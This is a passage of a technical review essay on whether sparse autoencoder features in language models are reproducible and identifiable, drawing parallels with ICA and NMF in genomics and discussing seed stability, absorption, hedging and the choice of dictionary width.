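Features that often occur together may be hard to recover, even if they sometimes occur apart. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that features are identifiable if, among other conditions, they rarely coincide. Each feature must be active on well under 1/√n of the tokens where any given other feature is active, where n is the number of true features. In their simulations, recovery dropped sharply near that limit. For 73,728 features, the limit would be about 0.4%. A feature for legal language and one for formal English surely overlap far more than that. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so such features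 may still be identifiable, but the proof doesn't cover them.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty have particular trouble separating a concept from a broader one that contains it. All Python is code, so a Python feature would be active only when a general code feature is also active. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the best solution under an L1 penalty never contains such a feature, however good the encoder is. Suppose the network represents a Python token as the sum of a "code" direction and a "Python" direction, both of length one and at right angles. Using both features gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along their sum gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.4, and reconstructs the token just as well. The SAE will therefore tend to learn "Python code" as one feature and leave the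 general code feature inactive on Python, even if the network itself represents the two separately.

Biologists can sometimes separate two linked processes by finding or making a sample in which only one of them runs. Interpretability researchers can write text that contains one of two linked concepts without the other. This works for legal language and formal English, but not for Python and code, because every Python program is code.

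## Do repeated runs find the same factors?

Even when a table has a single best factorization, an algorithm may not find it. FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, starts from a random direction and repeatedly turns it to make the values along it less like a bell curve. NMF starts from random tables D and Z and improves them in small steps, and an SAE starts from random weights. All three can get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves but that may be far from the best one. Which local optimum they reach depends on the starting point.

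Two runs can therefore disagree for two reasons. Either the data don't determine the factors, as when features always occur together, or they do and one of the searches failed. If one run has a clearly higher reconstruction error, its search probably failed, whereas two different dictionaries that fit equally well suggest that the data don't determine the factors.

### Ten runs on yeast

Kreil and MacKay (2003), in *Reproducibility Assessment of Independent Component Analysis of Expression Ratios From DNA Microarrays*, ran ICA ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The data came from 63 microarrays that compared unaltered yeast with unaltered yeast, which biologists had usually treated as noise. For each of the 45 pairs of runs, they matched up the factors and scored each match by

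s = (Σ aᵢbᵢ)² / (Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of gene i in the two factors. This is the square of the cosine similarity, so it ignores signs and scales. A score of 0.1 counted as an acceptable match and 0.6 as a good one, which correspond to cosines of about 0.32 and 0.77. On average, 88% of the factors had an acceptable match in the other run and 75% had a good one.

Of the 54 largest factors in one run, only 33 had a match in all nine other runs. Larger factors were much more likely to have a match. Kreil and MacKay measured a factor's size as the sum of squares of its contribution to the table, divided by the sum of squares of the table. Among factors with a size above 1%, 96% had an acceptable match in another run and 90% had a good one. Kreil and MacKay ended up with ten factors they considered reliable.

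They also tried leaving out part of the data. Dropping half of the genes disrupted the factors about as much as changing the seed. Dropping half of the samples was much worse. Only a quarter of the larger factors then had matches throughout, and fewer than one in ten had good ones. A factor can therefore reappear with many different seeds and still depend on which samples are included. *MetICA*, a paper on ICA for chemical measurements, also warns that some of the agreement between runs may come from a few particular samples.

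### Clustering the runs

Kreil and MacKay suggested a second run as a check. Icasso, a software package for ICA, makes reruns part of the method. *Independent component analysis reveals new and biologically significant structures* applied it to microarray data in 2006, running FastICA 50 times. Like the procedure of Kairov and colleagues, Icasso pools the factors from all the runs, clusters them by absolute correlation and gives each cluster a stability index. It keeps the centrotype of each cluster, the member that best represents the rest. Brain-imaging researchers also use Icasso and have required an index above 0.8, according to *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*.

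A stricter version drops the factors that don't recur. *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data* ran FastICA 100 times on bacterial data and formed a cluster only around a factor with about 50 near-copies, meaning factors whose absolute correlation with it was at least 0.9. It then flipped signs so that all the factors in a cluster pointed the same way, and averaged them. *robustica* warns that measuring similarity by correlation can bias the averaged weights, because ICA weights are so far from bell-shaped, and suggests Euclidean distance instead.

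For NMF, Brunet and colleagues compared how runs grouped the samples rather than comparing the factors themselves. In each run, they assigned every sample to its most active factor. *bioNMF*, which implements their method, describes making a table for each run, with a row and a column for every sample. An entry is 1 if the two samples were assigned to the same factor and 0 if they weren't. The average of these tables over many runs is the consensus matrix. An entry of 0.9 means that two samples were grouped together in 90% of the runs, and if all runs agree, every entry is 0 or 1.

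The cophenetic correlation summarizes the matrix in one number. Biologists compute it by treating 1 minus each entry as the distance between two samples, building a tree that joins the closest samples first, and correlating the original distances with the heights at which the samples join. Perfect agreement gives a correlation of 1. They mostly use it to choose the number of factors, and *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* says 30 to 50 runs are enough for that.

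This procedure assumes that k factors sort the samples into k separate groups. *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* objects that two factors can produce four groups, since each factor may be high or low in a sample. The consensus matrix then measures how consistently the runs group the samples, not whether they find the same factors. In both factorizations of the earlier table with two genes and two samples, sample 1 belongs to the first factor and sample 2 to the second. Runs that switched between the single-gene factors and the mixed ones would therefore have a perfect consensus matrix, even though the metagenes changed from run to run.

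In 2019, Kotliar and colleagues went back to comparing factors. Their method, consensus NMF, is designed for single-cell data. It pools the metagenes from many NMF runs, discards those without close neighbours in the pool, and clusters the rest into k groups. For each group, it takes the median weight of each gene to form a consensus metagene. It then holds these k metagenes fixed and recalculates the activities in every cell, because the activities from the original runs belonged to slightly different metagenes. One cell can have several active factors, such as one for its cell type and another for cell division.

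### How many SAE features come back?

The same question arises for SAEs on a much larger scale. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random initialization. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the total similarity of the pairs, once using the decoder vectors and once using the encoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

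By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine of the Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no shared partner in any of the other eight.

Song and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result. They also used the Hungarian algorithm to match decoder vectors, but they averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all matched pairs. Their TopK SAEs averaged 0.818 on Pythia-160M and 0.790 on Gemma-2-2B, so they concluded that high consistency is attainable.

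Runs can have an average match near 0.80 and still share only 30% of their features, because the share depends on the threshold and on how the matches are distributed. Suppose that three of ten features have matches at 0.94 and seven at 0.74. The average is 0.80, but only 30% of the features are shared with a threshold of 0.8, while all ten are shared with a threshold of 0.7. If seven have matches at 0.95 and three at 0.45, the average is again 0.80, but 70% are shared with a threshold of 0.8.

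That can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Pythia experiment by Song and colleagues, 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. For the overall average to reach 0.818, those pairs must average about 0.9, so more than half of all features must be above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to agree, which accounts for some of the gap, but the SAEs were different too. Song and colleagues' SAEs had half as many features and used a different part of the network. They also tried several settings and kept the most consistent one, which had only 20 active features per token. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap decreases with more features in the dictionary and with more active features per token, so the smaller dictionary and the low number of active features would both raise the overlap for Song and colleagues.

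The number of active features can greatly affect how many features recur across runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with 64, 128 or 256 active features per token, three SAEs at each setting. They called a feature stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other SAEs. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, about 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. Most features in the SAEs with 256 hardly ever fired, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. The activation vectors had 512 coordinates, and the spark condition allows at most half that many active features, which is 256. This may be a coincidence, but one would expect the guarantee of unique activities to break down at roughly that number.

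Training time also matters. At 64 active features, 15% of the features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion, excluding those that matched in only one of the other two SAEs. So a stability figure means little without the dictionary width, number of active features and length of training. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, gives an average similarity of only about 0.35.

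How the features are paired seems to matter much less. Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same result when they matched each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, which allowed several features to share a partner. For vision models, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired features first by their decoder vectors and then by the images on which they were active, and the methods ranked the same either way. The result depends more on what researchers count after the pairing, so it helps to report several measures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity, the share of features with similarity above 0.7, and the stricter share that meets Paulo and Belrose's definition.

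All these measures compare vectors, but Nelson and colleagues found that two SAEs with similar dictionaries can still activate different features on the same token. The stable features of Lim and colleagues mostly activate similarly to their matches. The activities of a feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. The disagreement that Nelson and colleagues found probably comes mainly from features without a close match.

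A researcher who wants to edit a model needs more than that. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ablated a feature in a vision model, then separately ablated its match from another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder vectors. The matches are clearly real, but in the worst setting most were too inexact for one ablation to replace the other.

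### Is TopK steadier than L1?

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even when both had the same number of active features. Song and colleagues found the reverse. Their L1 SAEs averaged 0.474 on Pythia-160M and 0.572 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with roughly 0.8 for TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They train many SAEs that differ only in their seeds. For each feature in one SAE, they count how many of the others contain a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's decoder vector. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table shows some of their results for one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each SAE.

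| SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

L1 SAEs have far more stable features than TopK SAEs here, but they reconstruct the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but an L1 SAE can come close to TopK on reconstruction and still have more stable features. The L1 SAE that does so explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE, but uses nearly three times as many active features per token (91 versus 32).

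The conflict is most likely due to dead features, which are never or almost never active. A dead feature gets almost no training signal, so its decoder vector stays close to its random starting point and has no counterpart in another run. Song and colleagues average over all features, and they note that the many rarely active ones in their L1 SAEs lowered the average. The L1 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues can't have had many dead features, because these would count as unstable and only 0.3% to 0.6% of features were unstable. Their training includes an extra loss that revives dead features, which may explain the difference.

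Song and colleagues' ranking also changed with the model. JumpReLU came sixth of seven designs on Pythia-160M and second on Gemma-2-2B. So L1 is probably steadier than TopK as long as its features stay alive, but testing this directly would require training both with the same recipe and applying both measures to the results.

### What the unstable features have in common

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their automatic descriptions were more often about spelling. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32% respectively. A typical unstable feature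 was active on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one on reflexive pronouns.

The unstable features also contributed little. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a set of stable features and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones. Switching off the unstable features removed more total activity but did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. This fits what Kreil and MacKay saw in yeast, where the large factors were the ones that reappeared across runs.

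However, activation frequency alone is a poor predictor of stability. Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would be stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they could identify the stable one 61% of the time using activation frequency, compared with 50% by guessing. Using the increase in reconstruction error after removing the feature, they could identify it 80% of the time. The best single predictor, at 82%, was how close a feature's decoder vector was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because there should be more ways to divide up such a region.

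More training doesn't get rid of unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. They think many of these features are different ways of dividing up the same region. To test this, they made artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the learned features still lay in roughly the same plane.

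The evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. The unstable features occupied effectively 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, and the main directions among one SAE's unstable features also described those of other SAEs well. But a random subspace of 460 dimensions, about 60% of the total, would capture about 60% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector, so a good deal of overlap is guaranteed. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

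### Pooled and ordered dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE using a method biologists would recognize. They pooled the features of several SAEs, skipping any feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. On a standard set of benchmarks, it did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on two others.

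The pooled SAE, like Icasso and consensus NMF, is built by running the method several times and keeping what recurs. But Icasso keeps the most central copy of a factor and consensus NMF takes a median, while the pooled SAE keeps whichever copy came first. It also has a fixed width and fills every place, even if some of the last features added aren't very stable. Consensus NMF freezes its metagenes before it recalculates the activities, whereas the pooled SAE continues to train its decoder vectors. After that training, some of the vectors reappeared less often than before. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

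All these methods have trouble when every run finds the same plane but different directions within it. The factors from different runs may not form a tight cluster, and their average can be a direction that no run found. The yeast cell cycle could cause this problem in genomics. If a method split the cycle into two waves at a different angle each time, Icasso would rate both waves as unstable, although every run had found the cell cycle. Comparing the subspaces that groups of factors span would avoid this mistake.

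Another approach is to change the training. PCA is stable partly because it ranks its factors by variance, and *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) ranks SAE features too. The method trains the SAE so that the first feature alone, the first two, the first three and so on each reconstruct the data as well as possible. On Gemma-2-2B, the early features were more consistent across runs than in SAEs that apply this idea only to a few large groups of features, but the late ones were less consistent, and average consistency over the whole dictionary was lower.

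Anyone comparing SAEs should check whether they started from the same seed, because shared starting values may make them look similar. On the smaller Pythia-70M, Wang and colleagues found that two ordered SAEs trained on different collections of text had an average similarity of 0.8 if they started from the same seed. They suspect that the late features had hardly moved from their starting values, which would mean the features already agreed before training. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2, which all started from the same seed.

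### Stable groups in data without structure

A method can find the same factors on every run even when the data is noise. PCA does this on a table of random numbers, as long as no two components explain the same amount of variance. The stability of Kreil and MacKay's ten reliable factors is therefore not enough to support their conclusion that the variation in their yeast data was not just noise. Every run also shares the method's biases. An L1 penalty that merges "Python" and "code" into one feature, for example, will tend to do so from any random start.

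The true features are known in artificial data, so researchers can check whether runs match the truth as well as they match each other. In the test by Song and colleagues with an oversized dictionary, the learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but 0.77 to those of another run. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result for ordinary SAEs on data in which some features were much more common than others. Two runs had an average similarity of 0.572 to each other and 0.479 to the truth. Agreement between runs can be lower or higher than accuracy, and nobody knows which is the case for real data.

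Biologists have run into this problem with consensus methods. Șenbabaoğlu and colleagues showed in 2014 that consensus clustering, which repeatedly groups random subsets of the samples, finds stable groups in data that have none. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this with simulated data forming a single bell-shaped cloud of samples. The consensus score kept improving with the number of groups, up to ten, the most tested. The cophenetic correlation for NMF was best at two groups. The right answer is one group, but neither method can give it because both compare only groupings with at least two.

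Such groups can be stable because genes are correlated, which makes the cloud of samples longer in some directions than in others. An algorithm that has to make two groups will tend to cut the cloud across its longest direction, and it will make nearly the same cut in every run.

The remedy is to measure how stable the results would be if there were no groups. M3C simulates many datasets that have the same correlations between genes as the real data but form a single cluster, then runs consensus clustering on each and scores its stability. If the real data score no better than most of the simulated datasets, there is no good evidence for groups, however stable they look. John and colleagues reanalysed seven published datasets and found two like this, one in which researchers had reported seven subtypes of lupus and one in which they had used NMF to identify seven subtypes of breast cancer.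 The smallest p-values for any number of groups were 0.15 and 0.27, so data without groups would fairly often score at least as well.

Subtypes may still exist, since a small study can miss real ones. The factors may also be meaningful even if there are no subtypes. M3C keeps the correlations between genes, which may come from real processes that vary smoothly from patient to patient without dividing them into groups.

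Shuffling the data gives a cruder baseline. *Whole transcriptome profiling of patient-derived xenograft models* ran NMF from 50 random starts on both the real table and a shuffled copy, and chose the number of factors with the largest gap in cophenetic correlation between the two. But if the shuffling breaks up the correlations between genes, almost any real dataset will have a higher cophenetic correlation than its shuffled copy, even if it contains no groups.

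SAE researchers have begun to use such baselines too. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary before comparing it with another, which preserves the angles within the dictionary but removes any real correspondence between the two. After the rotation, no feature had a match above 0.7. This is expected, because the closest of 8,192 random vectors with 512 coordinates typically has a cosine similarity below 0.2. The chance level is much higher for vectors with fewer coordinates. With 50 coordinates, the closest of only 200 random vectors has a similarity of nearly 0.4, so the average of 0.35 in *PhysSAE* is hard to interpret without a baseline for vectors of that size.

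The rotation rules out chance matches, but it can't show whether SAEs would also match on data without meaningful features. Gerasimov and colleagues came closer to testing this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so SAE training doesn't produce stable features from every network. But activations from a random network differ from those of a trained one in many ways, including their correlations.

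The closest counterpart to M3C would be to train several SAEs on random Gaussian data with the same correlations as the real activations. Li trained SAEs on such data, but matched their features only with those of SAEs trained on real activations. Matching features between the SAEs trained on random data would show how much of the stability of SAE features comes from the correlations alone.

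## How many factors are there?

Before running ICA, NMF or an SAE, a researcher has to choose the number of factors, and rerunning the method with the same number won't fix a bad choice. If there are too few factors, the method merges separate processes into one, which brain-imaging researchers call under-decomposition. If there are too many, a single process splits across several factors and other factors fit noise, which they call over-decomposition.

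Maximizing explained variance gives no stopping point, because adding a factor never lowers the best achievable fit. The method can always give the new factor zero activity. Factors that fit noise shouldn't improve the fit on samples held back from training, but scoring on those samples may not give a stopping point either. Way, Zietz and colleagues (2020), in *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities*, held back a tenth of their tumour samples, and the reconstructions of those samples generally kept improving as the number of factors rose from 2 to 200. A researcher could stop at a fixed share of the variance, such as 80%, but that threshold has no biological basis, and in the brain tissues two PCA factors passed it without separating the donors.

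### Where unstable factors multiply

Kairov and colleagues used stability instead. They ran ICA on their 37 cancer datasets, varying the number of factors, M, from 2 to 100, with 100 random starts for each M. For each M, they sorted the factors from most to least stable and plotted their stability indices as a curve. When M is small, the curve slopes down steadily from very stable factors to fairly unstable ones. When M is large, it has a long, low tail of factors with an index between 0.2 and 0.4. They fitted one straight line to the slope of the curves and another to the tail, and chose the number of factors at which the lines cross. This was 29 for METABRIC, the largest breast-cancer dataset, and between 15 and 30 for large datasets in general.

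The chosen number of factors explained between 45% and 75% of the variance, with a median of 56%, so explaining 80% would have required more factors in every dataset. The chosen number also grew more slowly with the number of samples than the numbers given by two standard rules for PCA. This is an advantage, because the number of processes in a tumour doesn't depend on how many patients a study recruited.

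Kairov and colleagues then followed several known processes through METABRIC as M grew. Proliferation, or cell division, was hard to detect with few factors. But once it had its own factor, that factor persisted up to M = 100, where it still matched the known proliferation metagene much better than any other factor did. A single factor matched the immune process from M = 4, but from M = 30 several did, and their top genes pointed to different types of immune cell, namely T cells, B cells and myeloid cells. This is formally over-decomposition, since one factor became three, but a biologist learns more from the three.

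The rule's choice of 29 factors for METABRIC looks a little low. The immune factor split one step later, and a factor for inflammation appeared only above M = 38, so a biologist who stopped at 29 would have reported a single immune process and missed inflammation. An earlier study had found the inflammation metagene by computing only 20 factors per dataset, so the number of factors needed to reveal the same process differs between datasets.

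Setting M too high did much less harm. When M rose to 100, 90% of the factors found at the chosen number still had a counterpart, and about 15% had split. The main side effect was a growing number of factors dominated by one to three genes, some of which may also be real. In METABRIC, the 98 genes that dominated such factors overlapped strongly with genes that are more active in tumours with the oestrogen receptor. Kairov and colleagues conclude that too many factors are "not dramatically detrimental" and present their chosen number as an advisable minimum, which seems the right way to use it.

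### Is there a right number at all?

The immune result suggests that one factor and three factors can both be correct, at different levels of detail. Stein-O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers applied NMF to head and neck tumours and normal tissue. Two factors separated the tumours from the normal samples, and five also divided the tumours into the two main clinical subtypes. Choosing the number of factors by how well they fit the data may miss this kind of hierarchy, and Stein-O'Brien and colleagues call how to choose the number an open problem.

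Way and colleagues tested the idea with 4,200 models. They used PCA, ICA, NMF and two kinds of autoencoder, which pass the data through a narrow layer instead of a wide, sparse one. They ran each method with 28 different numbers of factors and five random starts, on real and shuffled data from three collections of samples. No single number of factors was best. Strong signals such as tumour type were clearest with few factors, and subtler ones such as the activity of particular pathways were clearest with many. In healthy tissue, the factor that best distinguished men from women came from an NMF with 200 factors and relied on three genes, all on the Y chromosome. In neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, the best factor for extra copies of the MYCN gene came from an autoencoder with 50 factors. That factor also identified the cell lines with extra copies in a separate dataset. The pooled factors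 from every method and size matched more known gene sets than those from any single model.

Large models, however, get some of their advantage just from having more factors. A model with 200 factors has 200 chances to match a label, so its best match would tend to be better even if the factors were random. This can't explain the Y-chromosome factor, whose p-value is about 10⁻¹⁷⁵. But in the adult cancers, the best of 30,850 factors for sex had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and we would expect about 0.06 equally good matches by chance. This factor is convincing because its top ten genes are all on the X chromosome.

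### Splitting and absorption in wide SAEs

SAE features also split, much as the immune factor did. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that became three features in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. This feature splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", which together still cover the letter. Splitting can also make features less useful. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but may also turn into features that merely detect the word in any context.

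Feature absorption is worse because it is easy to miss. Chanin and colleagues compared how well SAE features and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, recognise the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a feature seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on the word "short". Instead, a feature for "short" activated, and its decoder vector included a small component in the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the one in the main "starts with S" feature, but the "short" feature's activation was about five times as high, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

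Ablating the "short" feature had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the feature's "starts with S" component. The "short" feature therefore encoded some of the first-letter information that the general feature would otherwise have encoded.

Absorption happens for the same reason that "Python" merges with "code": training favors one active feature over two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the width or the sparsity didn't eliminate it. Someone who looked only at the passages where the general feature is most active would call it "starts with S" and miss the exceptions. Absorption would be hard to anticipate from genomics, because the objectives of standard ICA and NMF don't improve when a general factor is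 switched off whenever a specific one is active.

### Hedging in narrow SAEs

A narrower SAE has less absorption but has another problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging in *Feature Hedging* (2025). They trained an SAE with one feature on artificial data with two. Let these be orthogonal unit vectors f₁ and f₂. Of 100 typical samples, 75 are zero, 20 equal f₁, and 5 equal f₁ + f₂, so f₂ never appears without f₁.

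Ideally the SAE would learn f₁ and ignore f₂, which gives a total squared error of 5. But suppose it tilts its one vector towards f₂ by an angle θ. If the encoder and decoder use the same vector and there are no constants, the error becomes

30 − (25 cos²θ + 5 sin²θ + 10 sin θ cos θ)

which is smallest at about 13 degrees, where it is only 3.8. The tilted vector contains about a quarter as much of f₂ as of f₁, and this is roughly what the trained SAE learned. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because adding some f₂ doesn't make the feature active any more often.

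Hedging is the SAE version of under-decomposition. It requires only a correlation between a concept that has a feature and one that doesn't, not a strict hierarchy. If the correlation is negative, the feature includes a negative amount of the missing concept.

To measure hedging in a language model, the researchers took trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, added 64 new features and continued training. If an old feature had included part of a new one, its decoder vector should move along the new feature's direction. They subtracted the movement along random directions as a baseline and compared widths from 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was most severe at 4,096 features and below, and it did not reach zero at any width tested. Since absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider and hedging gets worse as they get narrower, probably no width avoids both.

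### The number of active features

A TopK or BatchTopK SAE also needs a limit on how many features can be active on a token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this limit can have a correct value, though researchers often treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. The paper used artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with a limit of 11 recovered all 50. With a limit of 5, every learned feature was mixed with others that were correlated with it. This second SAE still had a lower squared error than the true dictionary with the same limit (2.73 versus 4.88), so choosing between those two by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

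Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when the limit is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Setting the limit too high was less damaging. With a limit of 18 active features, many of the learned features were still correct. Lowering the limit from 20 to 11 during training gave the right dictionary, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not.

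One suggested check for real models is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder vectors, which should rise when features are mixed. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when the number of active features fell below about 200. The features were also best at classifying labelled text at about 200, but many published SAEs use fewer than 100.

This is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but it doesn't show that 200 is the right number. The similarity curve can be flat over a wide range, so it is more useful for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. In the first-letter tests, also on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest features with 25 to 50 active features in the early layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The best limit may depend on the concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 active features was too many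 for some features and too few for others in the same SAE.

### What a larger SAE adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the extra features of a larger SAE are new or just finer versions of a smaller SAE's features. They compared SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 and 1,536 features. In the larger SAE, 657 features (43%) had no counterpart in the smaller one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Adding one of these to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, so these features supplied information it lacked. For example, only the larger SAE had a feature for "make sure", and the smaller one reconstructed the activations especially badly where that phrase occurred. Adding one of the larger SAE's other features tended to increase the error, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice.

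Some of the 657 might lack a counterpart even in a second SAE of the same size, because features vary so much between seeds. But variation between seeds doesn't easily explain the drop in reconstruction error, which suggests that the smaller SAE was incomplete.

Many of the remaining features were combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A small SAE can use six features, with two active on a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one has to be active. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked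 the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

In genomics, a biologist can usually separate fused processes by adding factors. But adding features to an SAE can also fuse concepts that a smaller SAE kept apart, because using one combined feature is sparser than using separate ones.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of basic features, and they recommend trying several and choosing the one that suits the task. *Med-SegLens* (2026) does this with SAEs for models that outline structures in medical images. It compares SAEs 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation vectors and chooses 16. The narrowest SAE had broad, mixed features, while the widest had split features and many dead ones.

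### Learning several sizes at once

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several SAEs of different sizes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B. Its first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activations on their own, and so do the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions, including the full one. A general feature among the first 2,048 can't leave a gap for a later feature to fill, because the smallest reconstruction doesn't include the later feature. (The ordered SAEs of Wang and colleagues take this further and treat every feature as a new level.)

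For example, in a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including the names Lily and Sue. An SAE with 1,000 features had a separate feature for each name, and its general feature no longer responded to them. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had the specific features, but its general feature still responded to both names.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one feature per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all benchmarks, while other designs often got worse.

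But the inner levels are narrow SAEs, and a level with 2,048 features is in the range where hedging is most severe. Chanin and colleagues therefore say the design trades absorption for hedging. They also noticed that hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Their version gives each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so that the errors partly cancel. Over ten seeds per setting, it beat both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on classification, on splitting and on one test of removing a concept. On a second removal test, which should measure the same thing, putting more weight on the inner levels worked better, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

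Matryoshka SAEs seem to help with absorption. Barez and colleagues warn that few comparisons of SAE designs properly account for differences between seeds, but a drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is probably too large for those differences to explain. The ordinary SAE may have been at a disadvantage, though, because 40 active features is a fifth of the number that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for the same model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every run or at every sparsity level.

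### Can stability choose the width of an SAE?

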